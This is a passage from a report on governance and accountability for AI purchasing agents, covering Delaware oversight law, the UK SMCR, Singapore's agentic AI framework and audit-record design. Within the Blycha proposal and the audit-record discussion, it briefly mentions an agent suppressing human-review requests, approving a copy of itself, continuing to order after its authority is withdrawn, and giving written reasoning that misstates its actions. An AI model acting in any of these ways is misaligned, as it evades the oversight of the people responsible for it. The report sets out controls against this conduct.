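Directors have to watch the company's most serious risks, though they don't have to review small purchases. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, this duty comes from *In re Caremark* (1996). Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that reports such risks to the board, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders who sue over such a breach rarely win.

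Three people died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit go ahead because the alleged facts suggested that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the company's most important risk.

The bottling plant's board could reasonably leave the counterfeit bearings to management. It should watch more closely if the same agent buys seals that touch the drinks, however cheap they are. In 2023 a Delaware court held, in a case about McDonald's, that officers as well as directors owe a duty of oversight.

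Blycha and colleagues go further, arguing that staff at most organizations use agents without approval, and that directors ought to know about harm from this use because they must keep themselves informed. This standard is sensible for a careful board but stricter than Delaware's, under which directors with a working reporting system usually aren't liable for what they fail to learn.

### Named senior managers in UK finance

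The Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires British financial firms to name the senior managers accountable for defined areas of the business. Each must be able to show that they took reasonable steps to manage their areas. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime never required senior managers to do every task personally. A bank's head of operations could therefore let an agent pay suppliers, but would have to justify the agent's limits and supervision if it paid a fraudster. According to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, regulators have decided against a separate senior manager role for AI, so responsibility stays with whoever runs the area that uses it.

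What counts as reasonable steps is less clear when no person made the decision. Sheldon Mills, who led a review of AI for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said the framework assumed decisions "made by people, approved by people" (Health & Protection). His review, published in July 2026, recommended that the FCA clarify how the regime applies as AI becomes more autonomous (CMS, *The Mills Review*). A parliamentary committee had already called for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance expected from senior managers (Addleshaw Goddard).

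The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on October 19. They cover three areas, including governance and accountability, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The lawyer David Rundle thought the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)).

In late November the FCA added a page on AI agents. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that a firm and its senior managers stay responsible for an AI system whether they build it or buy it. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. A senior manager who can't explain an agent's limits would clearly fall short, but how much testing is enough is a matter of judgment.

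The rules may also change. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes a bill that would take much of the regime's detail out of legislation and let regulators write more of it.

None of this applies to a bottling plant, but the plant could copy the basic idea by writing down which manager answers for each area where it uses agents. The list should cover supplier approval too, or it will leave out the buyer in the bearings case.

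### Singapore's framework

On January 22, 2026, Singapore's government launched a framework on AI agents for companies in any industry and called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). Following it is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

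Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) divides responsibility among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and how problems reach them. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, and cybersecurity teams protect them. Users must follow the company's policies and report faults. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority updated the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

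IMDA also recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, which would solve the shared login problem. The company should record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person. People generally shouldn't be able to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves, and the company should record each delegation.

The buyer who approved the fraudulent firm doesn't clearly belong to any of the framework's four groups, so the plant would have to add a group for whoever maintains the data the agent relies on. IMDA also allows a company to tie an agent's identity to a department or to another agent. That is enough for tracking, but an investigator needs to speak to a person, so the chain should always end with one.

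The framework's example of dividing these duties comes from PwC Singapore. For an application that drafts sections of internal reports, a "use case owner" answers for responsible use and makes sure people oversee it. A technology risk team advises on controls, another team builds and monitors the application, and subject specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it. The duties are clearly divided, but because of that review, the example can't show how well the arrangement would work for an agent that places orders nobody checks.

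### A legal person behind every agent

Blycha and colleagues address that case more directly in their November 2026 proposal. Besides the register described earlier, which ties each agent to a legal person, they want a responsible person to set out their judgment in advance as rules that software applies before each action. They compare this with someone who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The trades happen later without further approval, but they can fairly be attributed to the person who chose the prices.

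The comparison works well for the $5,000 limit, which someone at the plant set deliberately, but less well for the low price, because nobody considered whether the agent should buy at 40% below the usual price. Blycha and colleagues accept that written rules can omit something important. They propose a second check against broader standards in ordinary language, and would send doubtful cases to the responsible person.

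The paper's design would record each approval against a named person. An agent couldn't suppress a request for human review or approve one from a copy of itself. If there were a flood of requests, the system would narrow the agent's authority or require a second approver. These protections are useful, but the paper acknowledges that they don't improve the person's review.

A register also wouldn't settle who answers inside the company, because a company is a legal person and an entry could name only the company that owns the plant. That would help a supplier find out whom to sue, but the plant would still need its own record of which manager was responsible on the day of the decision.

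### A record that an investigator can use

The investigation in July has to establish what the agent and each of the six people knew months earlier. COSO suggests keeping enough to support an investigation when AI affects something significant, including prompts, outputs, system messages, the model version, its settings and any added tools. A purchase also needs a record of the authority behind it and of what people did afterwards. For the May order, the record might contain the following:

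| Question | What the plant keeps |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent's own identity, its owner that day, and whether it was acting for someone else |
| Who allowed it? | The version of the rules in force, who approved them and when |
| What did it know? | Copies of the quotes, stock count and supplier entry as they stood at the time |
| What was it running on? | Model version, instructions, settings and tools |
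| What did it do? | Each search, message and order, with times |
| What did the checks find? | The rules applied, the result of each and any warnings |
| What happened next? | Delivery notes, payment, and who opened each warning |

The copies matter because company data changes. If purchasing deletes the fraudulent firm from the supplier list in July, a link to the current list will no longer show what the agent saw in May. Neither the agent nor the people whose conduct the record might reveal should be able to edit it.

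The agent's explanation is useful but can't replace the other evidence. IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not accurately explain its actions. A better test is to rerun the decision with one fact changed. Suppose the agent chooses the fraudulent firm in 94 of 100 reruns with the original information, in 91 when the investigator removes the firm's quality certificate, and in 12 when the firm's price matches the other suppliers'. Then the low price was probably the main reason, and a rule that flags low prices would help more than a stricter check of certificates. The plant should run this test soon, because the AI provider may withdraw the model.

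If an investigation leads the owner to withdraw the agent's authority, the record should also show when the owner gave that instruction and when the agent stopped. Blycha and colleagues recommend keeping both times because an agent can go on placing orders in between.

The record can also change who deserves blame. If it shows that the clerk's comment in April never reached anyone, the fault lies mostly with whoever designed a comments box that nobody read. If the maintenance manager opened the comment on April 10 and did nothing, the manager has to answer for the two orders that followed, worth $9,000.
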